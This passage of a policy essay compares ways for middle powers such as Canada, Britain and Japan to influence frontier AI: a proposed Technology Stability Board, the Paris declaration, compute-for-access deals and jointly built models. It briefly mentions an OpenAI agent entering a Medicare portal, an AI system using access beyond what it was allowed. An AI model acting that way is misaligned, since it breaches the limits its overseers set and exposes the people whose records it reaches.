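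The G7's plans have since become more modest. Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, said in October that the group intends to rehearse its response to AI risks in finance, but officials had not set a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The exercise could at least teach finance ministries whom to call in an emergency, and knowing that would have helped Australia in September.

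### The Technology Stability Board

In mid-September, after a series of public warnings about AI, Carney said it would make sense to create a global "technology stability" board similar to the Financial Stability Board. Solomon discussed AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September and the proposed board with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. He said the board would evaluate models before their release (BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)).

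Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, was building a wider coalition at the same time, partly by text message. When he asked Carney to join, Carney replied within 10 minutes, "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. The United States, China, Britain and Japan had not signed by the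 next day, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

At Macron's meeting in Paris on 9 November, developers signed as well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several smaller companies agreed to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. That covers the setting in which OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. Their promise to support independent testing is much looser. It applies "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already withholds some models from testers could argue that it need not change anything.

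Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. Neither did the United States, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was weak. The text supports that complaint, because it contains no shared limit on risk and no penalty. The signatories' only agreement about a new international mechanism was on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

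Canada's Technology Stability Board was still a proposal in early December. The Canadian government is not known to have published a charter, budget or list of members. Solomon's talks suggest that he wants the G7, and perhaps the whole G20, to join. The G20 includes the United States and China. Carney met Chinese president Xi Jinping on 17 November and the next day urged Asia-Pacific leaders to coordinate their oversight of AI. But the Canadian summary of his meeting with Xi mentions no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

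The board's powers are just as unclear. Solomon spoke in September of evaluating models before release, and in November of countries cooperating on tests and incident reports. A central body could evaluate models before release only if developers gave it their unreleased models. National institutes could do most of the cooperation on tests and incident reports without a new body.

The Financial Stability Board is a less promising model for overseeing frontier AI than it sounds. Its recommendations matter because every member can impose them under its existing banking law. Canada and Britain have no such law for frontier developers, so a Technology Stability Board based on the same model could agree on a good testing standard that most of its members had no power to enforce.

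Others may also set the rules first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a standards authority modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). In September, Trump got technology executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Burnham wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees this as a chance for Britain to lead,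 but only if the United States and China join.

### Whether outsiders can influence frontier development

Advocates of a coalition argue that each country has little bargaining power alone. At a meeting in Ottawa in June, an AI policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", and that Canada therefore needed partners (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). Another speaker reported that people working on frontier models in California wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". If several rich countries require the same tests and incident reports, a developer can meet all their rules at once, and would lose a large market by refusing. A common standard also saves each government from writing its own.

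Leicht, writing before the June order, thinks the time for this strategy has passed. He argues that market rules influence foreign companies best when few politicians are paying attention and mid-level officials can settle the details, and that AI is now too prominent for that. If a foreign rule becomes expensive, the developer can enlist the White House against it. He praises the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice but doubts that the EU could enforce anything very burdensome.

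He also thinks the attempt is harmful. A country that uses its limited influence to make AI safer for the whole world has less left for its own needs, such as defences against AI-assisted crime or protection for workers who lose their jobs. He would like safety experts in middle powers to work on those problems instead.

Leicht's argument is strong against demands that would burden developers heavily, such as delaying a release or slowing down research, but weaker against demands they could easily meet. OpenAI and Anthropic have told Australian MPs that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, and both signed in Paris. A coalition that asked for little more than early warnings and a common reporting form would have a reasonable chance of getting them, and both would have helped Australia in June.

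In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends that governments secure access through long-term agreements with developers. A government would negotiate capabilities for its own use and set the terms on which its companies could buy the rest. One form is a compute-for-access deal, in which a country provides sites and electricity for data centres and the developer guarantees access to its models. OpenAI's agreements to build data centres abroad come close, but Leicht finds most of them too limited to supply a whole economy. He supports coalitions that bargain over supply, but thinks they should stay out of training models.

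He divides the dangers for an importing country into three levels, each with its own remedy.

| Danger | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer exploits its customers | Prices rise each year while the service gets worse | Systems that can switch between developers |
| Supply runs short | The developer needs its computers for a large training run | Several suppliers in different places, and some domestic computing power |
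| The exporter cuts off access | A government orders the developer to stop | Secure domestic systems for vital work, and a weaker model from an ally as a fallback |

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey object that even guaranteed access would not make the models safe. A customer has no say in how a developer trains a model, how closely it watches for bad behaviour or how fast it moves on to the next one. They propose that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. A few countries would start by sharing costs, access and the main decisions, and others could join later. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, and its partners could bring more computers or specialised data.

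Training a frontier model used to require enormous numbers of chips in one place. Newer techniques let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, which makes the partnership more practical than it was a few years ago. But nobody has demonstrated the most attractive of these techniques at the scale of the largest models, and they do not increase the supply of chips. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge both problems, and they also acknowledge that a partnership would not automatically put safety first. Leicht objects to the expense, warning that national attempts to reach the frontier fail slowly, so governments keep paying for years after they should have turned to imports.

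### How each approach would have fared in June

The June order would have defeated a coalition that relied on market access. Anthropic already wanted to sell to foreigners, but the US Commerce Department stopped it. Threatening to shut Anthropic out of Canada or Japan would have punished the company for obeying its own government. Even the EU, which has the largest pooled market of any group of middle powers, lost its offer of Mythos along with everyone else.

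To influence Washington, a coalition would have needed something the United States wanted, such as memory chips or lithography machines. It would also have had to act quickly, because the Commerce Department lifted the order within three weeks. Even then, stocks of chips would probably have outlasted the dispute. A coalition might have achieved more before the dispute by getting the United States to promise allies advance notice and an exemption for hospitals and cyber defenders. The trusted partners scheme could still provide both, but only as a favour that Washington could withdraw.

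Compute-for-access deals would have failed for a similar reason. The order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a data centre in Ontario would not have kept Fable 5 available to Canadians. Leicht had foreseen a cut-off, but as a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporter's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. The US government used it over a jailbreak, and Anthropic was selling Fable 5 worldwide again less than three weeks later. The threat is therefore easier to use than he thought, and a deal with a developer is worth less unless the US government also signs. Leicht considered the technology partnership between the UK and the United States the closest thing to a good template, but it had stalled even before the order.

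His advice about fallbacks held up much better. A weaker model from Mistral or Cohere would have been good enough for most paperwork, though not for finding the flaws that Mythos could find.

A multinational partnership with its own model would have fared best in June, had one existed, because the US government could not have switched that model off by writing to Anthropic. It could still have restricted the partnership's access to chips for its next model, since American companies design most of those chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea were exempt, but Singapore was not. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. If the US did restrict chips, those already in a partner's data centre would keep working, so the partnership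 would have some time to respond.

However, the partnership would not have prevented the summer's accidents. OpenAI's agent would still have entered the Medicare portal, even if the partnership's members had trained their own model carefully. "Access is not safety" is a fair criticism of Leicht's deals, but a country that owns a safe model still needs better defences at home and some influence over American developers to protect itself from unsafe models built by others.

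### Why coalitions come apart

Members of a coalition compete for the same investment. Suppose five countries agree to approve no new data centres until a developer accepts a shared duty to report incidents, and each values the duty at $200 million. The developer then offers a data centre worth $1 billion to the first country that leaves. That country gains $800 million by leaving, even if its departure ends the agreement. The others can keep it in the coalition only by making it lose more than that if it leaves, for example by closing part of their markets to it. EU countries have less of this problem with frontier models, because the European Commission enforces the rules and no member state can offer an exemption in exchange for investment.

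Access can divide a coalition in the same way. When the order arrived in June, Britain lobbied for its own exemption. This was sensible for Britain, but if it had succeeded, Britain, which had the best testers, would have had much less reason to help the other countries.

Many members also depend on the United States for their defence. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, and Britain's nuclear submarines carry American-made missiles. Neither government will lightly threaten Washington over an AI model, even a dangerous one. American trade pressure alone can also make a government back down, as it did when Canada dropped its digital services tax.

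Finally, states "disagree radically" about the strategic importance of AI, according to Chatham House, so they also differ in how much they will spend and what they will give up. Of the six countries compared here, Australia, Canada and Singapore were on Finland's list of signatories in September, and Britain, Canada and Japan were on the Dutch list of signatories to the Paris declaration in November. Only Canada was on both. Some of the gaps may reflect timing or diplomacy, since the Paris list grew from six states to nine within a day. Still, a coalition whose membership changes at each meeting will find it hard to make threats.

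A crisis might bring a coalition's members closer together. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson et al., 2026) recommends preparing treaty texts and separate agreements that governments could adopt quickly after an AI disaster, with limits on unacceptable risks already written in. Governments are often more willing to make sacrifices after a disaster, but they have little time then to negotiate the wording. An agreement on reporting incidents would be a good one to write first, because it would also be useful before a disaster.
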